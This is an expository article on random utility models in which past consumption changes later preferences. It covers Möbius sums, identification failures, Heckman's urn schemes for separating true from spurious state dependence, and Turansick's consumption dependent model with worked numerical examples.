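# Random utility models in which past consumption changes later preferences

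## Random utility when a choice is made once

A shopper who buys one brand of coffee this week may like that brand more next week because of the purchase. The shopper may have formed a habit or learned that the brand is good. Economists call this causal effect of today's consumption on tomorrow's preferences "consumption dependence", and Turansick (2025), in *Consumption Dependent Random Utility*, gives habit and learning as the two leading examples. Consumption can also make a person want something less, as when someone who ate fish yesterday wants anything but fish today.

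Random utility models with consumption dependence are mathematical models of repeated choice. In each period, a person chooses the option they like best from those available, and that choice changes the probabilities of the preferences they will have in the next period. A transition function maps today's choice and preference to a probability distribution over tomorrow's preferences. Whether consumption changes tastes can affect how long a discount raises sales. A shop that discounts a brand for one week may go on selling more of it for months if buying the brand changes tastes, but the extra sales should stop when the discount does if the regular buyers simply liked the brand all along.

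Dynamic random utility models extend the static random utility model, which does not include time. Psychologists began treating choice as partly random in the 1920s, and economists later adopted their models to describe differences between consumers. The static model came out of this work, and the dynamic models take nearly all their notation from it.

### Menus, orders and frequencies

Let X be a finite set of options, such as all existing coffee brands. A menu A is the set of options available on a given occasion, such as the brands on the shelf that day. A preference order, written ≻, ranks all the options in X without ties, and a person with that order chooses the highest-ranked option in the menu. There are n! possible orders of n options, so three options allow six orders and four allow 24.

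The analyst never sees an order. What the analyst sees is a choice frequency p(x, A), the share of occasions on which people facing menu A take option x. Static random utility explains these frequencies with a probability distribution ν over preference orders:

p(x, A) = the total weight ν(≻) of all orders ≻ that rank x first in A.

The model restricts choice frequencies only because the distribution ν is the same for every menu. If the analyst could pick a new distribution for each menu, the formula would fit any frequencies. With a single ν, the frequencies at one menu restrict the frequencies at the others.

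Suppose there are three brands and ν puts weight 0.5 on a≻b≻c, 0.3 on b≻c≻a and 0.2 on c≻a≻b. At the menu {a, b}, the first and the last of these orders put a on top, so p(a, {a, b}) = 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The same addition gives the other frequencies:

| Menu | Share taking a | Share taking b | Share taking c |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| {a, b} | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |
| {a, c} | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
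| {b, c} | – | 0.8 | 0.2 |

No single ranking summarises this table, because a beats b comfortably and b beats c by even more, yet a only ties with c. The three orders form a Latin square, a standard construction from voting theory in which each order starts one step further round the same cycle. With equal weights, two thirds of the choosers would prefer a to b, two thirds b to c, and two thirds c to a. The aggregate preference would then be cyclic, even though each order in the distribution is consistent.

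### Two readings of the weights

The 0.5 on a≻b≻c can be a share of people or a share of occasions. In the first case, half the shoppers in town have that ranking, each shopper chooses once, and choice looks random only because the analyst cannot tell the shoppers apart. In the second, a single shopper ranks the brands that way on half of all visits and differently on the rest. Lu and Saito (2020), in *Repeated Choice*, call these the population and individual interpretations. Economists have mostly worked with the first, although the model's psychological origins point to the second.

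People change their minds often enough to make the individual interpretation useful. Strzalecki's textbook *Stochastic Choice Theory* (2025) takes as its starting point that people reverse a substantial fraction of their choices when they face the same question again minutes or days later.

The usual explanation for the individual reading is that a person's choices depend on a state the analyst does not observe. *Random Utility, Repeated Choice, and Consumption Dependence* (Turansick, 2023) gives the example of a person who decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. The person sensibly bases the decision on the weather, but to an analyst without weather records, the choice appears random. Lu and Saito formalize this idea in a model where a person's utility depends on a state, such as mood, that changes from day to day according to a fixed random process. The probability of an option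 is the long-run share of days on which that option is best.

In a population, each member has one fixed ranking and follows it, so each is rational in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether a person whose ranking keeps changing is rational. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) points out that rationality has no equally direct meaning for such a person, and that the model may be loose enough to fit choices that are only boundedly rational. The umbrella story partly answers this worry by giving a good reason for the ranking to change.

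The individual reading has a problem when consumption changes later preferences, as drinking coffee may change the taste for coffee. A shopper whose local shop stocks only b and c never drinks a and never gets used to it. If the shop also stocked a, then after some months the same shopper might rank a first far more often. The menu would then have changed the long-run distribution of the shopper's preferences, but the formula above requires the same ν at every menu. The population reading avoids this problem as long as each person chooses only once, because no earlier purchase could have shaped anyone's taste. The individual reading cannot avoid it, because its frequencies come from repeated choices. Turansick (2023), in *Intertemporal Aggregation of Choice Data with Consumption Dependent Preferences*, characterises when, and by how much, static random utility misdescribes a repeated chooser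 for this reason.

### Regularity and the Möbius inverse

An analyst needs to know which choice frequencies static random utility permits to recognise such a failure in data. The simplest restriction, regularity, is that adding an option to a menu never raises the choice probability of an option already there. This holds because any order that ranks a first among a, b and c also ranks a first among a and b, so adding c cannot make a more likely to be chosen. In the table, the probability of a falls from 0.7 to 0.5 when c joins a and b. A rise would have refuted the model, whatever ν is.

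With three options, choice shares fit a random utility model whenever they satisfy regularity, meaning that adding an option never raises the share of an existing one. With four options, regularity is not enough. Suppose half the shoppers choose a from {a, b}. That share falls to 0.4 if the shop adds c, to 0.4 if it adds d instead, and to 0.25 if it adds both. Every addition lowers the share of a, which is consistent with regularity. But adding c lowers it by 10 percentage points when d is absent and by 15 when d is present, and no distribution over preference orders can produce that. The shoppers who switch from a to c when d is available rank c above a, and a above both b and d, so they would also switch if d were missing. The loss to c can therefore shrink as the menu grows but never increase.

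The Möbius inverse, whose values economists also call Block–Marschak sums, collects all comparisons of this kind into one calculation. It starts at the full menu, where q(x, X) = p(x, X), and works down to smaller menus, subtracting at each one whatever the larger menus have already accounted for:

q(x, A) = p(x, A) − the sum of q(x, B) over all menus B that strictly contain A.

In terms of choice frequencies, this is a signed sum of p(x, B) over all menus B that contain A, including A itself. The sign is plus if B has an even number of options beyond those in A, and minus if the number is odd.

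Each sum has a concrete meaning under random utility. The frequency p(x, A) is the weight on all orders that rank x first in A. Some of those orders would still rank x first if the menu were larger, and the subtraction removes them. What remains is the weight on the orders that place every option outside A above x, and x above everything else in A. Chambers and Turansick, in *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, state this result, which Falmagne proved in 1978, in the same notation. For option a in the example, the sums are these:

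| Menu A | p(a, A) | q(a, A) | Orders whose weight q(a, A) measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 0.5 | 0.5 | a first: a≻b≻c and a≻c≻b |
| {a, b} | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | c≻a≻b |
| {a, c} | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | b≻a≻c |
| {a} | 1 | 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 − 0 = 0.3 | a last: b≻c≻a and c≻b≻a |

The 0.2 is the weight that the example gave to c≻a≻b, and the zero is the weight on b≻a≻c, an order that nobody has. The other two numbers each cover a pair of orders, which the sums for b and c separate. For b at {b, c} the sum is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which is the weight on a≻b≻c and leaves nothing for a≻c≻b. For c at {a, c} it is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which is the weight on b≻c≻a and leaves nothing for c≻b≻a. The analyst has recovered the whole distribution from the frequencies. This works for any three options because each sum at a menu of two gives the weight on a single order, in which the option outside the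 menu comes first, the option whose sum is taken comes second, and the other comes last.

A weight cannot be negative, so under random utility no Möbius sum can be negative. Block and Marschak (1959) established this half of the theorem in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*. The other half, which is much less obvious, is that if none of the sums is negative, some distribution over preference orders generates the data. Li (2022), in *Dynamic Random Choice*, credits it to Falmagne and to a later paper by Barberá and Pattanaik. Random utility can therefore be tested by checking a finite list of inequalities in observable frequencies, even though the rankings are unobservable. The invented numbers above violate one of these inequalities, since the sum for a at {a, b} is 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.25 = −0.05.

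A diagram due to Fiorini helps explain why the second half holds. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, calls it the probability flow diagram. It has one node for every subset of X, with the full set at the top and the empty set at the bottom. An arrow leads from each set A to the set that remains after removing x, and carries the amount q(x, A). Any route from top to bottom removes the options one at a time, and the order of removal ranks them from best to worst, so every route represents a preference order. One unit of probability leaves the top, and because choice frequencies add up to one at each menu, the flow into each intermediate node equals the flow out. When no arrow carries a negative amount, the flow can be split into complete routes, and the amount on each route can serve as the weight of its order.

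The theorem needs data on every menu. The sum for a at {a} uses all menus that contain a, and few real shops vary their stock enough to offer them all. McFadden and Richter found a characterisation that also covers incomplete data, but *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) explains that the condition in general involves infinitely many inequalities, many of them redundant.

### Different distributions behind the same frequencies

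The distribution of preferences can be recovered cleanly in the example largely because there are only three brands. With four or more options, different distributions can produce identical choice frequencies at every menu. The standard counterexample is from Fishburn (1998). In one population, half the people have the order a≻b≻c≻d and half have b≻a≻d≻c. In another, half have a≻b≻d≻c and half have b≻a≻c≻d. When a menu contains both a and b, half of each population chooses a and half chooses b. When it contains only one of them, everyone chooses it. From {c, d}, half of each population chooses c and half chooses d. The two populations therefore have the same choice frequencies at every menu, even though they share no preference order.

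The data show how many people prefer a to b and how many prefer c to d, but not whether these are the same people, so they don't determine how the two halves of a ranking go together. In the flow diagram, two streams of size 1/2 enter the node {c, d} and two streams of size 1/2 leave it, but the data don't determine which incoming stream continues as which outgoing one. Turansick proves that non-uniqueness always has this form, in which two routes with positive flow meet and then separate again. The problem is widespread. The logit model, the most common random utility model in applied work, gives every order some weight, so with four or more options another distribution always fits its frequencies equally well.

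An analyst can restore uniqueness by ruling out enough orders in advance. Chambers and Turansick show that, with n options, a set of orders whose weights can always be identified from the data has at most (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2 members. That is all six orders for three options, 18 of 24 for four, and 50 of 120 for five. With nine options, the analyst must rule out more than 99.5% of the orders. When the options have more structure, a theory of choice can rule out some of the orders. If the options are lotteries and everyone maximises expected utility, choice frequencies identify the distribution, as Gul and Pesendorfer proved in 2006. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, extends this result to people who are averse to disappointment. Lin also finds that under weighted expected utility, another generalisation of expected utility, uniqueness holds with three prizes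 but fails with four or more.

Even without such restrictions, the frequencies determine the Möbius sums, each of which is the total weight on a group of orders. Two distributions that fit the same frequencies can therefore differ only in how they divide each group's weight among its individual orders.

Following the same people to a second purchase can reveal more. Suppose the shop stocks only a and b one week and only c and d the next, and nobody's taste changes in between. In Fishburn's first population, everyone who bought a later buys c, while in the second, everyone who bought a later buys d. An analyst with records linking each shopper's two purchases can therefore tell the populations apart. In both populations, the first purchase is perfectly associated with the second, even though buying a has not affected anyone's taste.

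## Why past choices predict later ones

People who have done a thing before are more likely to do it again than people who have not, and Fishburn's populations are an extreme case of this. There is usually more than one possible explanation. *Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) illustrates one of them with voting. Someone who voted Republican in 2016 is more likely to vote Republican in 2020 than someone who voted Democrat in 2016. This can be true even if the first vote did not affect the second, because political preferences tend to last and an analyst can infer something about them from the 2016 vote. In their slides on the paper, Frick and colleagues add that the 2016 vote would be uninformative about the 2020 vote only if preferences in the two years were completely independent.

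Voting for a party could also change a person's later preferences. Someone who votes for a party for the first time may start to feel like one of its supporters and judge its next candidate more kindly. Frick and colleagues rule this out for most of their paper by assuming that past choices have no effect on current utility. That assumption may be wrong for real voters, and their voting records could look much the same whether it is right or wrong.

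### Three kinds of dependence

History dependence is a statistical association between past and present choices, whatever its cause. One possible cause is consumption dependence, in which consumption changes later preferences, as it does through habit or learning in the coffee example. Another is preference dependence, in which tomorrow's preferences depend on today's preferences but not on what the person consumed. Both can occur in the same person.

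The explanations differ in what they imply would have happened if the person had chosen differently. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, says that past experience has a genuine effect if an otherwise identical person without that experience would behave differently in the future. Suppose two coffee shoppers have the same preferences today, but one drinks brand a and the other drinks brand b. If their preferences tomorrow follow different probability distributions, there is consumption dependence. The analyst can't observe what the same shopper would have done after drinking the other brand, and so has to infer the effect from other evidence.

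Two examples from Turansick show that an association between past and later choices may reveal little about its cause. In one population, habit is so strong that whatever people choose today is their favourite tomorrow, and half of them start with x and half with y. In the other, half the people live where it always rains and wear rain jackets, while the rest live where it never rains and wear T-shirts. Today's choice predicts tomorrow's perfectly in both populations, and the two-period choice frequencies are identical, even though consumption changes later preferences only in the first.

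Which explanation is right can matter a good deal for policy. Heckman's example is a disagreement about unemployment in the 1970s. Both accounts in it predict that people who were unemployed before are more likely to be unemployed again. Edmund Phelps argued that people who are out of work miss experience that would make them more employable, so a short-term policy that prevents unemployment also lowers it in the long run. Cripps and Tarling assumed that some people are more prone to unemployment than others and that a spell without work does not affect later spells, which would mean that a short-term policy has no long-term effect.

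Psychologists have had a similar debate about experiments on cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding conflicting attitudes), as Frick and colleagues mention. In the classic design, people rate several objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. The chosen object's rating tends to rise. Choosing the object may have made people like it more, or the choice may only have revealed a preference that the first rating was too coarse to pick up.

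### Heckman's urns

Statisticians first studied the problem systematically in research on accidents. They wanted to know whether people who have had one accident are more likely to have another because they were always accident-prone or because the first accident raised their risk. They initially tried to answer this from the number of accidents each person had, but failed. Bates and Neyman showed in 1951 that answering it requires panel data, which follow each person over time and record when each accident happened.

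Heckman explains the possibilities with urns. Each person has an urn of red and black balls, draws one ball per period and then puts it back. A red ball means that an event happens, such as an accident, a year in work or a purchase of brand a. If everyone's urn has the same mix and the mix never changes, past draws don't help predict later ones.

If the urns differ between people but never change, someone who has drawn many red balls probably has an urn with many red balls in it, so the record helps to predict the next draw. The record only helps the analyst work out which kind of urn the person has had from the start, much as the 2016 vote helps to work out a voter's politics.

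In a third scheme, people start with identical urns, and anyone who draws a red ball gets extra red balls, which makes red more likely next time. Drawing a black ball adds nothing. Heckman also describes a version in which the extra red balls stay only until the next black draw. This version would fit an effect of work that lasts through an unbroken spell of employment and disappears when the spell ends. In both versions, people who started alike come to differ because of what they happened to draw.

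The contents of an urn can change over time without past draws causing the change, as Heckman's fourth scheme shows. People again start with identical urns, but after every draw, whatever its colour, they discard a random portion of the balls and replace them from a large common stock, so the urns come to differ by chance. Past draws still help to predict later ones because some of the old balls remain, but each draw becomes less informative as time passes.

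Heckman calls the effect in the urns with added red balls "true" state dependence. State dependence is "spurious" when an analyst doesn't properly account for lasting differences between people and so mistakes past experience for a cause of later choices. Past experience still predicts later choices in that case, but only because it reflects those differences.

True state dependence is also broader than consumption dependence, since it covers changes in prices and constraints as well as in preferences. Work experience, for example, may raise a woman's wage and so make her more likely to work next year, even if her taste for work stays the same. Heckman tentatively attributed 49% of the estimated effect of past work on married women's later employment to higher wages. The other 51% could include changes in preferences, but also the fixed costs of starting a job.

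### Two meanings of "state dependence"

In recent decision theory, "state dependence" means nearly the opposite of what Heckman meant by it. For Heckman, the state is a situation the person has been in, such as having a job, and the question is whether being in it affects later behavior. For Turansick, the state is something outside the person's control that changes over time, such as the weather, and preferences depend on it regardless of what the person consumes. Readers of both literatures can easily mistake a claim about one explanation for a claim about the other.

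| Source | Name for the effect of past experience or consumption | Name for tastes that last or change on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Heckman | true (or structural) state dependence | heterogeneity, a possible source of spurious state dependence |
| Frick and colleagues, slides | consumption-dependence | choice-dependence |
| Turansick | consumption dependence | state dependence |

"Preference dependence" means the same as Turansick's "state dependence" but avoids the ambiguous word "state". "History dependence" is also somewhat ambiguous. Frick and colleagues mostly use it for any association with the past, but in a footnote on brand choice they contrast it with consumption dependence and use it to mean lasting differences in taste.

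Applied researchers have largely kept Heckman's vocabulary. *Dynamic Consumer Demand at Large Scale* (2026), a study of repeated shopping across many product categories, uses "state dependence" for the influence of a shopper's previous purchase in the same category. *A unified interpretable choice modelling framework with non-linear utility functions* (2026) uses the term for travel choices in a Swiss survey, where people who had just chosen the car or the train were more likely to choose it again. The trips were hypothetical, and the paper warns that the result reflects inertia between survey questions rather than habits formed by real travel. A finding labelled "state dependence" therefore may not be an effect of consumption.

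### Two worlds that a third period separates

Suppose an analyst has records of shoppers who chose between brands a and b in two consecutive weeks. In world one, half the shoppers choose a with probability 0.8 every week and the other half choose it with probability 0.2. Each shopper's choices are independent from week to week. In world two, every shopper first chooses a with probability 0.5, then repeats their last choice with probability 0.68, because consuming a brand makes them more likely to prefer it.

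In world one, the share of shoppers who choose a twice is

½ × 0.8² + ½ × 0.2² = 0.32 + 0.02 = 0.34,

and the share who choose a and then b is

½ × 0.8 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

In world two, the share of shoppers who buy a twice is 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34, and the share who buy a then b is 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16. The brands are symmetric in both worlds, so b twice also has a share of 0.34, and b then a has 0.16. These shares are the same in both worlds, so the analyst cannot tell the worlds apart with two weeks of data, however many shoppers there are.

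The shop could tell the two worlds apart if it gave everyone a free packet of a in the first week and nobody drank anything else that week. In world one, half the shoppers would choose a in the second week, as they would have without the gift. In world two, 68% would choose it in the second week, about 56% in the third and 52% in the fourth, as the effect of the gift wore off.

Without such an experiment, a third week of ordinary records is enough:

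| Choices in weeks one and two | Share of shoppers in both worlds | Chance of a in week three, world one | Chance of a in week three, world two |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| a, b | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| b, a | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| b, b | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The middle two rows show the same choices in opposite orders. In world one, shoppers who lean towards a and shoppers who lean towards b are equally likely to produce "a then b", since 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.2 × 0.8. The people with that record are therefore an even mix of the two types, and their chance of choosing a next is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5. The same goes for "b then a". Only how often a shopper has chosen a affects the prediction, because the record is only evidence about a fixed tendency.

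In world two, only the latest choice affects the next one. A shopper chooses a with probability 0.68 if their latest choice was a, and 0.32 if it was b. We can therefore tell the worlds apart by the order of past choices, even among people who have chosen each brand once.

### Where the order of choices misleads

This test can miss a real effect of consumption. The classic Pólya urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. Unlike Heckman's main example, it reinforces both colours equally. After either "red then black" or "black then red", the urn holds two balls of each colour, so the chance of red is 0.5. Order makes no difference, although every draw has changed the urn. A population of unchanging urns, with shares of red spread evenly between zero and one, gives every sequence of draws the same probability as the Pólya urn does.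 Heckman notes that such a match exists for any symmetric Pólya urn, provided that the fixed shares follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between zero and one. In these cases, panel data cannot show whether the draws changed the urn or the urns differed from the start, however long the records are.

If only red draws add balls, the results no longer match those from unchanging urns, which would make "red then black" and "black then red" equally likely. If the urn again starts with one ball of each colour, "red then black" has probability ½ × ⅓ = 1/6, while "black then red" has probability ½ × ½ = 1/4.

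Drifting tastes can lead to the opposite mistake, which is to see an effect of consumption where there is none. In world three, half the shoppers start out preferring a and half prefer b. Each week, every shopper keeps the same favourite with probability 0.68 and switches with probability 0.32, regardless of what they drank. Shoppers buy their current favourite whenever both brands are on the shelf. With both available, purchases follow the same probabilities as in world two, in the third week and every later week. A shopper who bought b last week is likely to buy it again because the preference behind that purchase has probably lasted. An older purchase of a adds no information about the shopper's current favourite once last week's purchase is known. More weeks with the same menu can't distinguish the two worlds, but changes in the menu might.

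The order of a shopper's past choices helps show whether consumption changes preferences only if the shopper's tendencies would otherwise stay fixed. If tendencies drift for other reasons, recent choices are better evidence of current tendencies than old ones, so order matters even if consumption has no effect. Heckman says in a note that his simple test between urns with fixed contents and urns whose contents change with the draws assumes that the data did not come from urns whose contents drift regardless of the draws.

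This problem arises in Heckman's employment data, which cover 332 married white women in the United States who were aged 30 to 44 in 1968. Between 1968 and 1970, 49 of them worked in exactly two of the three years. If each woman had had a fixed chance of working, about 16 women would have followed each of the three possible orders. Instead, 24 worked in the first two years, 20 in the last two, and only five in the first and third. The order test would reject fixed tendencies, but it would be hasty to conclude that working one year made women more likely to work the next.

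Heckman's fuller model allowed for children, education, family income and other measured influences, and let the unmeasured ones change over time. He found no evidence that recent work experience affected these women's employment. The unmeasured influences had an estimated correlation of about 0.89 from one year to the next, which was enough to account for the persistence. Among women aged 45 to 59, he did find some evidence of an effect of recent work, but an estimate that ignored lasting differences between women was more than ten times as large as one that allowed for them (1.46 against 0.136).

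These estimates depend on an assumption that Heckman did not test, that earlier choices do not affect the unmeasured influences on later ones. He gives a reason to doubt it, which is that women may spend more time building skills in the years when they work, and the data do not record that time. The skills would then be among the unmeasured influences, and the model would count them as a difference between women even though working had produced them. Heckman acknowledges that some of what looks like drift may therefore be an effect of past work.

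## Transition functions: how one period's choice shapes the next period's preferences

A model can't separate the effects of past choices from lasting differences between people, even in theory, unless it specifies what carries over from one period to the next. Turansick does this with a transition function, t(x, ≻), which maps the option x that a person consumes today and their current preference order ≻ to a probability distribution over the orders they may have tomorrow. The probability of a particular order ≻′ is t≻′(x, ≻).

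Suppose a shopper ranks three brands of drink a≻b≻c, but the shop has run out of a, so the shopper drinks b. Suppose also that drinking a brand moves it to the top of the shopper's ranking with probability 0.4 and otherwise leaves the ranking unchanged. Then t(b, a≻b≻c) puts probability 0.4 on b≻a≻c and 0.6 on a≻b≻c. The function t must be defined for every pair of an option and an order, including c and a≻b≻c, because this shopper would drink c if the shop had nothing else. With three brands there are 18 such pairs, and t assigns each one a distribution over the six orders.

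### From orders to choice frequencies

The data for a two-period model are a random joint choice rule, p(x, y, A, B), which gives the share of people who choose x from menu A in period one and y from menu B in period two. For any two menus, these shares add up to one.

In Turansick's consumption dependent random utility model, or CDRUM, each person starts with an order ≻ drawn from an initial distribution ν. The person faces menu A and consumes x, the option in it that ≻ ranks highest. They then draw a new order ≻′ from t(x, ≻), face menu B, and choose y, the option in it that ≻′ ranks highest. Adding up everyone who ends up with x and then y gives

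p(x, y, A, B) = Σ ν(≻) · t≻′(x, ≻),

where the sum runs over all orders ≻ that rank x first in A and all orders ≻′ that rank y first in B. Data are consistent with CDRUM if one ν and one t produce the right frequencies for every pair of menus.

This example uses the three-brand population from earlier, with weight 0.5 on a≻b≻c, 0.3 on b≻c≻a and 0.2 on c≻a≻b, and the transition function just described. The shop stocks only b and c in week one and all three brands in week two.

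| Order in week one | Drinks in week one | Order in week two | Buys in week two | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a≻b≻c | b | a≻b≻c | a | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
| a≻b≻c | b | b≻a≻c | b | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| b≻c≻a | b | b≻c≻a | b | 0.3 |
| c≻a≻b | c | c≻a≻b | c | 0.2 |

So 30% of people choose b and then a, 50% choose b twice and 20% choose c twice. If the shop had stocked a in week one, everyone would have drunk their favourite, no ranking would have changed, and half the shoppers would have bought a in week two. Running out of a for one week therefore lowers its share the next week from 50% to 30%.

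In the formula, menu A affects tomorrow's preferences only through what the person consumes from it, so seeing a brand on the shelf without buying it doesn't change those preferences. The initial distribution ν does not depend on menu B, so people in the model don't plan ahead.

CDRUM can also describe a population as a mixture of people who each have a fixed list of preference orders: one for period one and, for every option x, one for period two after consuming x. Turansick uses these lists to build a test of the model. The lists also specify what the same person would have done after a different experience, which was Heckman's question. With three brands, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible lists. The analyst never sees a whole list, because each person consumes only one option in period one.

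### More than two periods

For longer records, Turansick lets each transition function take the whole past as its input, meaning every option the person has consumed and every order they have had. With three periods, the formula becomes

p(x₁, x₂, x₃, A₁, A₂, A₃) = Σ ν(≻₁) · t¹≻₂(x₁, ≻₁) · t²≻₃(x₁, x₂, ≻₁, ≻₂),

where the sum runs over orders that rank x₁ first in A₁, x₂ first in A₂ and x₃ first in A₃. Each further period adds one more factor of the same kind, so the formula extends to any finite number of periods.

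Some of the earlier examples need this longer memory. In the Pólya urn, the chance of drawing red depends on how many red balls the person has drawn so far, not just on the latest draw. The drawback is that the number of possible histories grows quickly. With three brands, the function for week two has 18 possible inputs and the function for week three has 324.

An analyst can avoid this growth by assuming that only the latest period matters and that the same t applies in every period. Turansick makes both assumptions in an earlier paper and calls the result the Markov random utility model. This is the version that matters for long-run choice frequencies.

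### What the transition function depends on

A transition function may use both of its inputs, one of them, or neither. Its formula for two-period choices is simpler when the function doesn't use both.

| What t depends on | Turansick's name for the case | Share choosing x from A, then y from B |
|---|---|---|
| The choice only | pure consumption dependence | p(x, A) × the chance that an order drawn from t(x) ranks y first in B |
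| The preference only | pure preference dependence | the total weight on pairs of orders that rank x first in A, then y first in B |
| Both | – | the full CDRUM formula |
| Neither | – | p(x, A) × the share that chooses y from B in period two |

If t depends only on the choice, everyone who drank b today has the same distribution of preferences tomorrow, whether b was their favourite or they settled for it because the shop had run out of a. This is a strong assumption, and the three-brand example violates it. Shoppers whose favourite was b still rank it first in week two, while those who settled for it go back to a with probability 0.6. In the 2025 paper, Turansick calls a choice-only transition function "state independent" because the preference order represents the state of the world.

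If t depends only on the preference, running out of a for a week doesn't affect its sales the next week. Turansick points out that Li's *Dynamic Random Choice* is such a model. If t depends on neither input, knowing the first choice doesn't help predict the second. Preferences in the two periods can still follow different distributions, for example because the second week is hotter and everyone becomes more likely to want iced coffee.

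Turansick's two populations with perfectly correlated choices show how little a single table of choices may reveal about t. In the habit population, t(x) puts weight only on orders that rank x first, so it depends only on the choice. In the population with rain jackets and T-shirts, t(x, ≻) puts probability one on ≻ itself, so it depends only on the preference. Let x be the jacket and y the T-shirt, and suppose half of each population starts out preferring each:

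| Menu in period one | Menu in period two | Habit | Unchanging preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | {x, y} | half x then x, half y then y | half x then x, half y then y |
| {x, y} | {x} | half x then x, half y then x | half x then x, half y then x |
| {x} | {x, y} | everyone x then x | half x then x, half x then y |

The two populations have the same choice frequencies as long as both the jacket and the T-shirt are available in period one. The frequencies differ if everyone has to start with the jacket. In the population with strong habits, everyone then wants to keep wearing it, while in the other population, the people who live where it never rains go back to T-shirts.

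Perfect negative correlation is just as ambiguous. It could come from people who always want whatever they did not have last time, as Turansick notes, or from weather that alternates between rain and sunshine.

### A logit model with a bonus for the last choice

Applied models usually start from utilities and derive the orders from them. A common way to include past consumption is to add a bonus for repeating the last choice:

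utility of x = v(x) + γ · 1{x chosen last time} + fresh noise.

Here v(x) is the option's ordinary appeal, and the bracketed term equals one if the person chose x last time and zero otherwise. The person is more likely to repeat a choice if γ is positive and less likely if it is negative. In a logit model, the noise is independent across options and follows a Gumbel distribution. Each option's weight is then e raised to its utility without the noise, and the probability of choosing it is its share of the menu's total weight.

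These weights also give the probability of a whole preference order. Suppose brands a, b and c have equal appeal and γ = ln 2. After a person drinks a, the brands have weights of 2, 1 and 1. Brand a comes first with probability 2/4, and b then comes ahead of c with probability 1/2, so a≻b≻c has probability 1/4. Similarly, c≻b≻a has probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. Doing this for all six orders gives the distribution t(a).

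The transition function here depends only on the previous period's choice, not on its preference order, because the noise that shaped that order does not carry over. World two in the earlier example, where every shopper repeats their last choice with probability 0.68, is a model of this kind with two equally appealing brands and γ ≈ 0.75.

The same equation can also describe a shopper whose tastes never change but who faces a switching cost. *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity* (2022) shows that a bonus for repeating a purchase is equivalent to a switching cost if the cost of moving to a given brand is the same from every other brand. The paper also describes dependence on the last purchase alone as a limited form of habit formation. Someone who bought brand a for ten weeks and then brand b once would get the bonus only for b.

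### Noise that lasts and people who differ

If some of the noise lasts from week to week, the transition function no longer depends only on the choice. Suppose γ is zero, so consumption has no effect (world three), and each shopper keeps last week's noise with probability 0.36 and otherwise gets fresh noise. With two equally appealing brands, a shopper keeps the same favourite with probability 0.36 + 0.64 × ½ = 0.68. The transition function now depends only on the preference order, because this week's order helps predict next week's noise.

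Frick and colleagues study preferences that stay the same with some probability and are otherwise redrawn from a fixed distribution. They describe this as a rather strong form of taste persistence.

Lasting noise can also make a real effect of consumption look larger than it is. If γ is 0.75 and shoppers keep their noise with probability 0.36, they repeat their last choice with probability 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.68, or about 0.80. An analyst who assumed the noise was redrawn each period would estimate γ at about 1.36, nearly twice the true value.

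Lasting differences between people have a similar effect. In *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021), households choose among four brands, including Heinz. The utility of brand j to household i is

αᵢ(j) + βⱼ · 1{j chosen last time} + fresh noise,

where αᵢ(j) is the household's permanent taste for the brand and βⱼ is a bonus that can differ between brands. For simplicity, this version leaves out prices and any effect of how long a household has been buying the same brand.

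Each household in this model has its own transition function, which depends only on choice. Across the whole population, however, t also depends on preferences, because a household's current preference ranking is evidence about its permanent tastes. World one, where each shopper chooses a with a fixed probability of 0.8 or 0.2, is the case without any bonus. In that world, someone who ranks a first this week will rank it first again next week with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

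In world one, the prediction for week three depends on the orders in both earlier weeks, so the population's transition function must include both. An analyst who fits a model with only one week of memory may mistake this longer memory for an effect of consumption.

### Choosing lotteries

In CDRUM, people consume exactly what they choose. Frick and colleagues use a richer setting in which people choose between lotteries, and a lottery's outcome determines both what a person consumes today and which menu they face tomorrow. In the published model, preferences evolve independently of consumption, so a person's history only needs to list the menus they faced and the lotteries they chose. The 2017 working paper extends the model to let past consumption affect utility directly, and histories there also include what the person received from each lottery.

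This addition makes it possible to vary consumption while holding choice fixed. Suppose a shop sells sealed bags of coffee, half containing brand a and half brand b. Among shoppers who chose a bag from the same menu, chance decides who gets which brand, so the two groups start with the same distribution of preferences. If they then face the same menu and choose differently on average, the difference must come from the coffee they drank. This comparison isn't possible in CDRUM, because people who consume different brands from the same menu must have had different preference orders to begin with.

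Applying for school places is a real example of choice between lotteries. Suppose two schools offer after-school care, but only school 1 has a cheap programme. An analyst wants to know what parents at school 1 would choose without it. Parents at school 2 are a poor guide because they may have chosen their school for different preferences. If school 1 allocates its places by lottery, Frick and colleagues propose looking at parents who applied there, lost the lottery and had to use school 2.

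That comparison assumes that the school a child attends does not change what the parents want. If it does, parents who lost the lottery may now want different things from those who won, even though the two groups were alike when they applied. The extended model allows for this because it records what each person received as well as what they chose.

The lottery model is also broader than CDRUM because today's choice can change tomorrow's menu, and people can plan for this. However, its axioms rely on people maximising expected utility over lotteries. Turansick notes that these axioms lose much of their meaning when people choose from a finite set of ordinary options, as they do in CDRUM.

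### Preferences that respond to what others appear to want

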